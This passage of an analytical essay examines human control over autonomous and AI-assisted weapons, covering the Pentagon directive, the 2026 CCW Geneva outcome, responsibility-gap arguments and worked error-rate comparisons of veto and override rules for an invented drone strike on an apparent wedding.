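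A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public, so the January 2023 version is still the one to rely on. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a quick revision shortened testing or made commanders and operators less able to use their judgment.

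Officials sometimes describe the existing policy as stricter than it is. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", but the directive does not require this. The official added that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use. That is consistent with the directive but leaves open how responsibility is divided among them.

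### Control and judgment in the UN text

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) worked for three years, mostly from a draft known as the rolling text, which the chair introduced in 2024 and kept revising. The group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) would have states ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control across the lifecycle" of these weapons. It also calls for realistic simulations, training for operators and the chain of command, and measures against unintended bias, including bias in data sets. Kahn (2025) notes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the rolling text also refers to automation bias.

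The UN draft's "context-appropriate" is about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels", but the draft refers to control as well as judgment. Someone can exercise judgment before launch and have no control afterwards, so including "control" could matter a good deal to an operator who wants to call off a strike. The phrase "across the lifecycle" could weaken that protection, because a state could argue that careful design and testing make up for having nobody on duty during the attack.

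By the group's last session, in September 2026, the word order had changed to "control and human judgment". "Human" now modifies only "judgment", which might suggest that a machine could exercise the control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. In another transcript, Turkey stated that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing law and doesn't require constant direct human control at every phase. According to a United Nations record of the same session, one delegate welcomed the addition of predictability, explainability and traceability as foundations for meaningful human control.

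### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The member states then met in Geneva for a week to decide what to do with the experts' work. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. But the CCW decides by consensus, which in practice gives every member a veto.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the conference's text changed on the last night. On Friday afternoon it still provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol". At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation said that Moscow had not authorised negotiations of any kind. By half past three,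 both phrases had been removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which gives the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument but does not open treaty negotiations. States will decide afterwards whether it will be binding.

The legal news site Jurist reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia held that the existing law of armed conflict already covers these weapons. It names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leading the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The American position had hardened over the previous two years. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted for a UN resolution on military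 AI in 2024, then joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against a similar one the next time.

Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called the result "an empty agreement". The campaigners' view seems more accurate, since the states that removed the word "negotiate" can also block a binding protocol in 2028. Løvold thinks the supporters will have to go outside the CCW, as states did for the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, neither of which Russia or the United States joined.

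### Sparrow's argument that nobody is responsible

If a drone attacks the wedding by itself, it may be unclear whom to blame. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that this alone makes such weapons wrong to use. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A war can be just only if someone can justly take responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills, the candidates are the designers, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine.
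3. It is unfair to blame the designers if they disclosed that the weapon might choose wrongly, or if it acted in ways they could neither predict nor control.
4. It is unfair to blame the officer, because the officer's orders don't determine what the weapon attacks.
5. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer.
6. So nobody is responsible, and using the weapon is wrong.

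Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders don't fully control but aren't responsible for them as adults are. The comparison shows that he has in mind weapons with more autonomy than this drone. The drone's software sorts gatherings into categories that people gave it. Someone also chose to let it attack gatherings in one of those categories, so Premise 4 is much weaker for a weapon like this.

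Many critics argue that commanders are still responsible. Kahn points out that armed forces already have rules for assigning responsibility when a ship runs aground or a plane crashes, and expects them to write similar rules for autonomous weapons. But someone can be responsible under a rule without deserving blame, and Sparrow's first premise is about what is just. An officer who sends out a drone knowing that it can't recognise weddings deserves the blame, whatever the drone then selects. If thorough tests had shown no problem, blaming the officer would satisfy a rule but wouldn't be just.

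The designers are sometimes better candidates for responsibility. ARI argues that brittleness and opacity are problems of design rather than operation, and that how well anyone can oversee a system is largely settled once it is fielded. A company that knew its training data contained no weddings, but still advertised 95 per cent accuracy, could hardly rely on premise 3. Designers have less say over how the military uses their products, though. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon now wants vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and that it took coercive action against Anthropic for refusing to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons.

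A third possibility is to hold the state responsible. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. The American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should also have to pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons when no individual was at fault. Families could then seek compensation from the state, provided it admitted the strike. After the American missile attack at Radda, however, Yemeni officials paid the compensation. Paying from a treasury also does little to deter the people who make the decisions.

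In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reject premise 1. People accept that engineered products fail at some low rate, and a failure within that rate need not be anyone's fault, but whoever set the rate has to justify it. In the invented valley, someone decided that software which wrongly labels 50 in a thousand civilian gatherings was good enough to use in attacks on people, and must justify that decision even if the fiftieth strike surprised everyone.

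States at least agree that the machine can't be responsible for the strike. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomes a paragraph of the rolling text recognising that responsibility can't pass to machines. That paragraph restates premise 5, but it doesn't identify the person who is responsible. In most realistic versions of the wedding strike, somebody ignored a limitation they knew about, so there is no responsibility gap. A gap does arise when the engineer, the commander and the operator each have part of the relevant knowledge and nobody has put it together.

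### Blame for deferring and for overriding

With a decision-support system, a person makes the final decision and can make a fatal mistake whether the label is right or wrong. Suppose one operator sees a wedding but defers to the label "terrorist gathering" and approves the strike, which kills the wedding guests. Another operator sees a wedding and vetoes the strike, but the men are fighters who kill two soldiers a week later.

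Given what each knew, the first operator, who approved a strike, is more at fault than the second, who vetoed one. In the valley where one gathering in a hundred is hostile, an operator who vetoes a strike on an apparent wedding is right 98 times in 100. The second operator made the same reasonable decision as those 98 and had bad luck. The crew could also have kept following the men after the veto, but nobody can undo a strike. Unless the label had changed the first operator's mind, they approved an attack on people they believed to be civilians.

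Deferring to the label is sometimes reasonable. If it rested on an intercepted call that the operator could not check, it would be sensible to give it more weight than a strip of cloth on a car, even if the call turned out to be mistranslated. Whoever designed the screen also badly served an operator who saw only a score of 95 per cent and could not find out what it was based on. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes a "moral buffer" that forms between people and what their machines do, and a label on a screen can easily serve as one.

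An operator with the power to order a strike can also override the system by firing. If the operator mistakes the guests for fighters and dismisses a correct "civilian" label, the strike will kill them. This is worse than mistakenly vetoing a strike. The label was a warning, and checking it would usually have taken a few minutes.

### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex system fails, blame tends to fall on the closest human operator, however little control that person had. She compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

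One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Many early accounts nonetheless attributed the accident to operator error.

In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez was partly to blame, since police said a television programme had been streaming on her phone. But Uber had put one person in the car for hours with almost nothing to do except notice when the software was wrong.

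Military strikes fit less neatly with Elish's claim that blame lands on the nearest human. The Pentagon punished nobody for the 2021 Kabul strike, nor did the Navy for shooting down Iran Air 655. When the victims are foreigners, an armed force may protect its operators as well as its machines, and then nobody is blamed.

Either pattern can affect what the operator does. Suppose the operator cares only about avoiding blame. They risk blame for vetoing if the men turn out to be fighters, and for deferring if the men turn out to be guests. In the valley with 10 hostile gatherings, when the operator disagrees with a "hostile" label, the gathering is civilian about 47 times for every time it is hostile (44.55 to 0.95). This operator would therefore defer only if they expected about 47 times as much blame for a mistaken veto as for a mistaken strike. In the valley with 200 hostile gatherings, the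 ratio is 36 to 19, so a little less than twice as much blame would be enough to make them defer.

Those figures have to include the chance that anyone discovers the mistake. Letting fighters go is hard to overlook when their escape is on video and they attack a patrol the next week. But if the force counts everyone it kills as a terrorist, the operator faces no penalty for a mistaken strike. Even a mild reprimand for letting fighters go then makes deferring to the drone's label the safer choice for the operator in either valley.

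Some evidence from medicine suggests that following a machine's advice protects people from blame. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient came to harm. When the system had advised standard care, people judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to do something unusual gave no similar protection. Officers on a military board may judge differently from a jury, but a drone operator could easily expect the same treatment.

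### What an inquiry would need

To tell a reasonable mistake from a careless one, investigators have to reconstruct what each person knew at the time. For the strike on the courtyard they would need:

- the video as it appeared on the operator's screen, with the radio traffic and chat messages
- every label and score the software displayed, with times, and the data behind them
- what the operator thought before the label appeared, any objection they made, and who received it
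- how long the operator had, which controls worked, and what superiors had said about speed
- the exact software version and settings, with its test results and known failures
- what anyone later established about the people in the courtyard

The software version matters because a trained network contains no written rules that would explain its label. ARI contrasts such networks with older systems such as Aegis and Patriot, which follow rules that engineers wrote, so investigators can work out afterwards why one reacted as it did. If the force has kept the network's version and inputs, investigators can run it again with the rifles removed from the picture and see whether the label changes.

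The Pentagon's directive partly provides for this. It calls for data sources and technologies that relevant personnel can audit and explain, and its principle of traceability covers methods, design procedures and documentation. Those clauses mostly concern how the system was built. They would help to show that nobody had tested it on weddings, but not that an operator had objected to its label. The same is true of ARI's proposed certificate for new systems, which would list training data, known failure modes and suitable uses.

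Forces should also record the strikes that operators stopped. If a force keeps files only on strikes that went wrong, it can't tell whether an operator who vetoed a strike on real fighters is careless or has usually been right. Operators may also write down fewer doubts if a prosecutor could read them. The US Air Force handles a similar problem after crashes by holding a confidential safety investigation, separate from the inquiry that lawyers and commanders can use.

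### The case against a human at every decision

Kahn objects that putting a human in the loop "engenders a false sense of security", because others relax when they know someone is checking, while the checker is overloaded or trusts the machine. Human intervention can also cause accidents. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the pilot does not touch the stick, because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than a person can. Under the Navy's manual, pilots must "remain out of the loop" but watch closely. They are still responsible for the aircraft.

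A catapult launch satisfies both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for control without the pilot's hand on the stick, because the computer does what the pilot wants and the pilot understands it. But everyone on deck knows within seconds whether a launch has worked, and the Navy has a very long record of launches. Nobody has a comparable record for gatherings in a valley, and the armed force may never learn what it hit. The example therefore supports giving machines tasks they have been shown to do better than people, and they haven't been shown to be better at telling weddings from meetings.

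Kahn's warning does apply to one way of requiring human involvement. In the invented valley, the operator misjudges twice as many civilian gatherings as the software does, and the results depend heavily on what power the operator has. The figures are again based on the assumption that 10 in 1,000 gatherings are hostile and that errors are independent.

| Who decides | Civilian gatherings attacked | Hostile gatherings attacked |
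|---|---|---|
| The software alone | 49.5 | 9.5 |
| The operator alone, whatever the label | 99 | 9 |
| The software, with an operator who can veto | 4.95 | 8.55 |

Giving this operator the whole decision would double the number of weddings attacked, while a veto would spare most of them. The veto would spare none if the operator approved everything. Having an operator could then do harm, because a commander who believed that someone was checking each label might send the drone to valleys where they would never have let the software attack by itself.

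## Rules for settling the disagreement

The operator's veto is one of several rules an armed force could adopt in advance. It could always follow the software's classification, or always follow the operator's. It could allow a strike only when both classify the target as hostile, which gives each a veto, or allow one when either does. It could also refer disagreements to a third person, or hold fire until more evidence arrives.

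The table uses the valley with 1,000 gatherings, 10 of them hostile, to give a rough estimate of each rule's consequences. As before, the software classifies 95 per cent of gatherings correctly and the operator 90 per cent. The table also assumes that any extra person or source is as accurate as the operator, and that all errors are independent.

| Rule | Civilian gatherings struck | Hostile gatherings missed |
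|---|---|---|
| The software decides | 49.5 | 0.5 |
| The operator decides | 99 | 1 |
| Both must say "hostile" | 5 | 1.5 |
| Either can order a strike | 144 | 0.05 |
| A second operator settles disagreements | 19 | 0.2 |
| Both say "hostile" and a further source confirms it | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Nobody ever strikes | 0 | 10 |

Requiring the drone and operator to agree before a strike works well because independent mistakes seldom coincide. If either can order a strike alone, a civilian gathering is safe only when both identify it as civilian, so the number of civilian gatherings struck is 990 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) = 143.55. Few commanders would openly choose that rule, but they could drift into it by letting the drone attack whatever it labels hostile and letting the operator strike gatherings the drone has labelled civilian.

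The agreement rule also assumes that the operator never gives way. In Holbrook's online experiment, people gave way about two thirds of the time. If operators did that whenever the software said "hostile" and they saw a wedding, the rule would allow strikes on 4.95 + ⅔ × 44.55 ≈ 35 civilian gatherings. If they gave way 8 per cent of the time, roughly as often as the West Point cadets followed wrong advice, it would allow about 9. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured the rate for drone crews. But they show that the same rule could prevent more than four fifths of the software's mistaken strikes or less than a third of them, depending on how often operators give way.

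### Asking a third person

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule in which a second person settles disagreements between a person and an AI system. The first person and the AI decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, the second person's answer is final. The paper applies the rule to six existing datasets covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrests. In every dataset, the rule was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and it needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human decisions.

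The rule was also less accurate than the AI alone in every dataset. It can beat both the AI and the human majority only if people and the AI are about equally accurate and don't make the same choices too often. In the real data their choices overlapped, and in five of the six datasets people's choices were even more similar to each other's than to the AI's.

The third-person rule does worse if the second operator's judgment depends on the first's, as it may when both watch the same video. Suppose the second operator copies the first's answer half the time and otherwise judges independently. The rule then leads to strikes on about 59 civilian gatherings instead of 19, more than if the software decided alone, because the second operator endorses many mistakes that the software had caught.

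A second operator's judgement is a weak reason to overrule the first operator, even if it is fully independent. If the first sees a wedding and the second sees fighters, two equally reliable judgements cancel out. The chance that the gathering is hostile then returns to the 16 per cent implied by the drone's label alone.

### How sure an attacker would have to be

Error totals can't settle which rule is best until someone decides how bad each error is. Let missing a hostile gathering count as one unit of harm, and hitting a wedding as k units. If the chance of hostility is p, a strike has an expected harm of k × (1 − p), and holding fire has an expected harm of p. The strike does less harm when

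p > k × (1 − p), which is the same as p > k / (k + 1)

If the two errors are equally bad, k is 1 and the chance of hostility has to exceed 50 per cent. If hitting a wedding is nine times as bad as the other error, k is 9 and the chance has to exceed 90 per cent.

In the valley with 10 hostile gatherings, a gathering that the software and the operator both label hostile has only a 63 per cent chance of being hostile. At k = 9 that isn't enough to justify a strike. The agreement rule produces 4.95 × 9 + 1.45 ≈ 46 units of harm, against 10 for never striking, so a force with no other evidence would do less harm by holding fire. If a further independent source also indicates that the gathering is hostile, the chance rises to 94 per cent, and requiring such a source reduces the harm to about 7 units. If 200 of the 1,000 gatherings are hostile, agreement alone brings the chance to 98 per cent and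 no further source is needed.

Nobody can measure k, though, and it changes with the situation. Missing a hostile gathering may do little harm if the crew can follow the men home, but a great deal if the men are about to ambush a patrol. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue on similar grounds against requiring a single level of certainty for all attacks. They use their own formulas to show how the considerations affect each other, but they decline to name a threshold and warn against treating a targeting decision as a mechanical calculation.

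The formula is perhaps more useful in reverse, for working out how a commander's decision weighs the two possible mistakes. In the first valley, a commander who follows a "hostile" label when the operator sees a wedding is acting as if missing a hostile gathering were at least 47 times as bad as hitting a wedding. In the valley with 200 hostile gatherings, the same decision only requires missing one to be about twice as bad.

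### Why some refuse to trade one error for the other

If a commander in that second valley thinks letting fighters go is a little more than twice as bad as killing wedding guests, the threshold falls below the 35 per cent chance that the gathering is hostile. Under the formula, the commander should then bomb what is probably a wedding.

Haque (2012) rejects this kind of balancing in *Killing in the Fog of War* because of its implausible implications. Haque argues that soldiers may not intentionally kill anyone they believe to be a civilian or don't reasonably believe to be a combatant. They may need more certainty than this minimum, depending on how bad each error would be. Even then, Haque gives extra weight to the moral difference between killing people and allowing harm to happen.

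*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replaces Haque's reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, which requires that the target is more likely than not a combatant. It also argues that giving extra weight to killing above that threshold counts the same consideration twice. The two positions would differ over some strikes that both the software and the operator favour, where the probability that the target is a combatant is 63 per cent. Neither would allow a strike on the apparent wedding, where the probability is 35 per cent, however much the commander wanted the fighters.

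Other objections concern who decides to kill. In *Robots and respect*, Robert Sparrow concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted, but argues that such targeting would still be wrong because of what attackers owe the people they target. The ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) describes killing someone without human involvement in the decision as the purest form of reducing a person to "a thing to be processed".

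This objection applies to software that can order a strike, but not to software that can only prevent one, since holding fire kills nobody. It also applies to some human decisions, because an officer who spends 20 seconds checking that a target is male is also processing him.

Someone can refuse to add up deaths and still support autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller defend their use while assuming that nobody may violate one person's rights just because fewer people would die in total.

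### The argument for a veto

There is an argument for giving both the operator and the software a veto that doesn't depend on choosing a value for k:

1. Nobody can undo a wrongful strike, but a force that holds fire can often strike later.
2. A crew watching a gathering can usually afford to wait.
3. If it is doubtful whether people are civilians, the attacker must treat them as civilians.
4. A "civilian" reading from a competent operator or well-tested software is a reason for doubt.
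5. So either reading should stop the strike until new evidence removes the doubt.

The first premise is about keeping options open and doesn't imply that deaths caused by escaped fighters are any more reversible than the deaths of guests. The third is the legal presumption, and lawyers dispute its exact strength. The fourth is easier to challenge than it looks, since an operator who calls every gathering a wedding provides no information. The conclusion gives each side only the power to pause a strike, and new evidence can end the pause.

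The second premise fails when time is short, such as when the men are getting into their cars or a patrol is driving towards them. According to Articles of War, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussing the 2023 manual, said the law still lets commanders act "at the speed of relevance".

Urgency makes it worse to spare real fighters, but it doesn't make the people in the courtyard any more likely to be fighters. At a 2 per cent chance of hostility, almost no emergency would justify a strike. At 35 per cent, a threat to a patrol might justify one for someone willing to weigh the risk of killing civilians against the risk of sparing fighters, though not for Haque. The patrol may also be able to stop or turn round, which would remove the urgency without killing anyone.

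Schmitt and Schauss note that weaker armed groups have learned to complicate their enemy's targeting by looking like civilians and fighting close to them. If apparent weddings are never attacked, fighters have a reason to stage them. Suppose they do this so well that the operator recognises only half of the hostile gatherings. When the software labels a gathering hostile and the operator sees a wedding, the chance that it is hostile then rises from 2 to about 10 per cent in the first valley, and from 35 to about 73 per cent in the second.

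The operator's veto is still right nine times in ten where hostile gatherings are rare, but it is usually wrong where they are common and well disguised, which is a real drawback of the rule. At k = 9, even a 73 per cent chance that the gathering is hostile isn't enough for a strike. A commander who suspects a disguise would do better to look for evidence that is hard to stage, such as confirmation from the bride's village that she married that day.

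The software in the example is more accurate than the operator, but the operator's veto still prevents nine tenths of the software's mistaken strikes. A less accurate judge can help a more accurate one if they make different mistakes.

If the software were accurate enough, however, the veto would do more harm than good. Suppose the software finds 99.9 per cent of hostile gatherings and wrongly flags one civilian gathering in 1,000. In the first valley, if it labels a gathering "hostile" and the operator disagrees, the chance that the gathering is hostile is about 53 per cent. If the software wrongly flags only one civilian gathering in 10,000, the chance rises to about 92 per cent, and at k = 9 the commander should then overrule the operator.

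Testers would find it very hard to show that the software wrongly flags no more than one civilian gathering in 10,000. To be 95 per cent confident of this, they would need to test it on about 30,000 civilian gatherings without a single mistake, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Someone would also have to find out what each gathering really was.

### Arkin's machine that refuses

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has spent years designing weapons that refuse unlawful strikes. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he argues that such machines could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target, even at the risk of being hit. It doesn't act out of fear or revenge. It also doesn't have to distort new information to fit prior expectations, the way the crew of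 the Vincennes apparently did.

The first of these advantages is smaller over the valley because the operator is already safe on another continent. The last is doubtful if the software received the same bad tip as the crew or was trained on examples without weddings.

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype tested in simulation. Its "ethical governor" permits firing only if the mission's rules require an attack and no rule forbids it. The operator can stop a strike immediately without explanation. But to make the robot fire after the governor has denied permission, two people must send separate authorisations and the operator must acknowledge each rule the strike would break. The system also reports the override to superiors and lawyers. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave this override out, so that the system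 "can only err on the side of not firing".

The stop control and the override have to be separate. In the paper's logic table, an override reverses the governor's decision. If one switch served as both, an operator might press it to stop a strike, the governor might then detect children and withdraw permission to fire, and the switch would restore it. Communications of the ACM quotes Arkin describing the stop as a big red button, distinct from the override, which needs two people.

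One simulated mission, similar to the wedding case, recreates a 2006 incident in which the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The prototype notified its user that the mission required an attack on the fighters but that the law forbade one, because they were in a cemetery, which counted as cultural property.

Everyone in that scenario knew that the men were Taliban. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone can ensure that such a robot classifies people correctly when fighters don't wear uniforms. If the governor receives the label "terrorist gathering" as a fact, it may not apply the rules against attacking a wedding, because it can enforce the law only on the scene as the software has classified it.

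Arkin concedes much of this. He wrote that machines might outperform soldiers in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. He was writing about wars between states and excluded the counterinsurgency campaigns of the time. In a later article, he suggested specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. His case does not cover a gathering of unidentified people in a valley.

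### Whether a "civilian" label should bind the operator

Arkin's refusal could still be useful in the reverse case, where the software labels a gathering civilian and the operator thinks it is hostile. In the first valley this happens with about 94.5 gatherings in 1,000, and only 0.45 of them are hostile. A binding "civilian" label would spare the other 94. Overriding it would be justified only if missing a hostile gathering were more than about 209 times as bad as hitting a wedding, or more than eight times as bad in the valley with 200 hostile gatherings.

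A binding "civilian" label would work much like an entry on a list of sites that crews must not attack, which weakens the objection that commanders would be taking orders from software. A stronger objection is that the label may mean only that the software found nothing suspicious. Galliott, in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, avoids this problem with a narrower machine veto, much like the safety net that Devitt and colleagues propose, which covers only protected symbols, protected sites and signals of surrender. Such a veto would protect few weddings, though, because guests don't normally display protected symbols such as the red cross.

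The drone's label may also be wrong while soldiers are under fire. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* calls for guidelines on when a person may override a weapon, and raises the question of what the operator should consider when an enemy accepts no limits of its own. That question concerns overrides that stop an attack, but an override that starts one needs stricter guidelines.

When a gathering threatens nobody in the next few minutes, I think the operator should have to follow a tested "civilian" label until new evidence arrives. If soldiers are already under attack, Arkin's two-person override is a reasonable exception, as long as the second person has looked at the evidence and isn't just supplying a code.

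### Automating the confident cases

Outside the military, economists have studied which decisions to give to AI and which to people. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people judge online whether factual statements were true, while an AI model estimated the probability that each statement was true. Under the best policy, the AI decided whenever its estimate was below about 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, and people decided the other cases after seeing the AI's estimate.

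| Who decided | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without the estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with the estimate | 74.9% |

People did worse on the confident cases mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16 per cent were false. They also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when the AI's rating favoured neither answer. Agarwal and colleagues later estimated that with a much better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy would still give people 13.9 per cent of the statements, but would improve accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone.

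The same policy would let the drone over the valley attack without consulting anyone whenever it was confident enough. The experiment doesn't support that. It treated marking a false statement true and marking a true one false as equally bad, but at k = 9 a 69 per cent chance of hostility is far too low to justify a strike. The researchers could also check the AI's estimates against a database of correct answers, which an armed force can seldom do for gatherings. Someone who agrees with Sparrow would object even if the numbers were right.

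Half of the policy still applies, because when the software is confident that a gathering is civilian, automating the decision means holding fire. In the first valley, it labels about 941 of the 1,000 gatherings civilian and misses 0.5 hostile gatherings on average. If those labels are final, the operator examines only the other 59 and can spend about 17 times as long on each. The totals are the same as under the agreement rule, with 5 civilian gatherings struck and 1.5 hostile ones missed.

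This has a drawback, however. An operator who sees only gatherings labelled "hostile" knows what the software thinks before looking at the video.

### Handling a dispute

Mixing in some gatherings that the software has labelled civilian would reduce that problem, as long as the operator still records a judgment before seeing any label. The armed force can also use these records to measure how far its operators move towards the software's label, as Love and colleagues did with their coloured displays. Those participants learned the right answer after every trial, though, and drone crews would need the same feedback whenever someone can establish what a gathering was.

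If either reading is "civilian", nobody fires. Anyone who wants to override that reading must give evidence that the other side hasn't already taken into account. "The software is 95 per cent confident" doesn't qualify, because it only repeats the label. An intercepted call from the compound ten minutes ago would, if the software didn't use it for the label. The operator should be able to stop a strike without explaining why at the time, as in Arkin's design, because an operator who has to fill in a form first may be too late.

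The dispute then goes to someone with independent evidence. In the first valley, if "civilian" labels are final, this would happen for about 45 of every 1,000 gatherings. The commander who ordered the surveillance because of a tip is a poor choice, and so is another analyst with the same video. Someone who can call the village, or who has intercepts that neither the operator nor the software has used, is much better.

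Reversing a "wedding" reading should take a lot of evidence. An independent source as reliable as the operator is nine times as likely to label a gathering hostile if it is hostile than if it is civilian, so each such source that labels it hostile multiplies the odds of hostility by nine. When the software and the operator disagree, the chance that the gathering is hostile is 2 per cent. One such source raises it to 16 per cent, two to 63 per cent and three to 94 per cent. At k = 9, justifying a strike would take either three such sources, each independent of the others, or one that is far more reliable than the operator.

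Software could help the person settling the dispute by looking for evidence against each answer. Ramos thinks AI might have changed the outcome of the 2009 firefight by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but still wants a person to decide whether to use lethal force. The agreement rule alone would not have helped in that firefight, since all of Ramos's sources agreed.

An armed force could also let its analysts pause a strike. Under this rule, their report of children in Uruzgan in 2010 would have stopped the helicopters until someone countered it with better evidence. If none arrives before a gathering breaks up, the crew doesn't fire, and fighters will occasionally escape.
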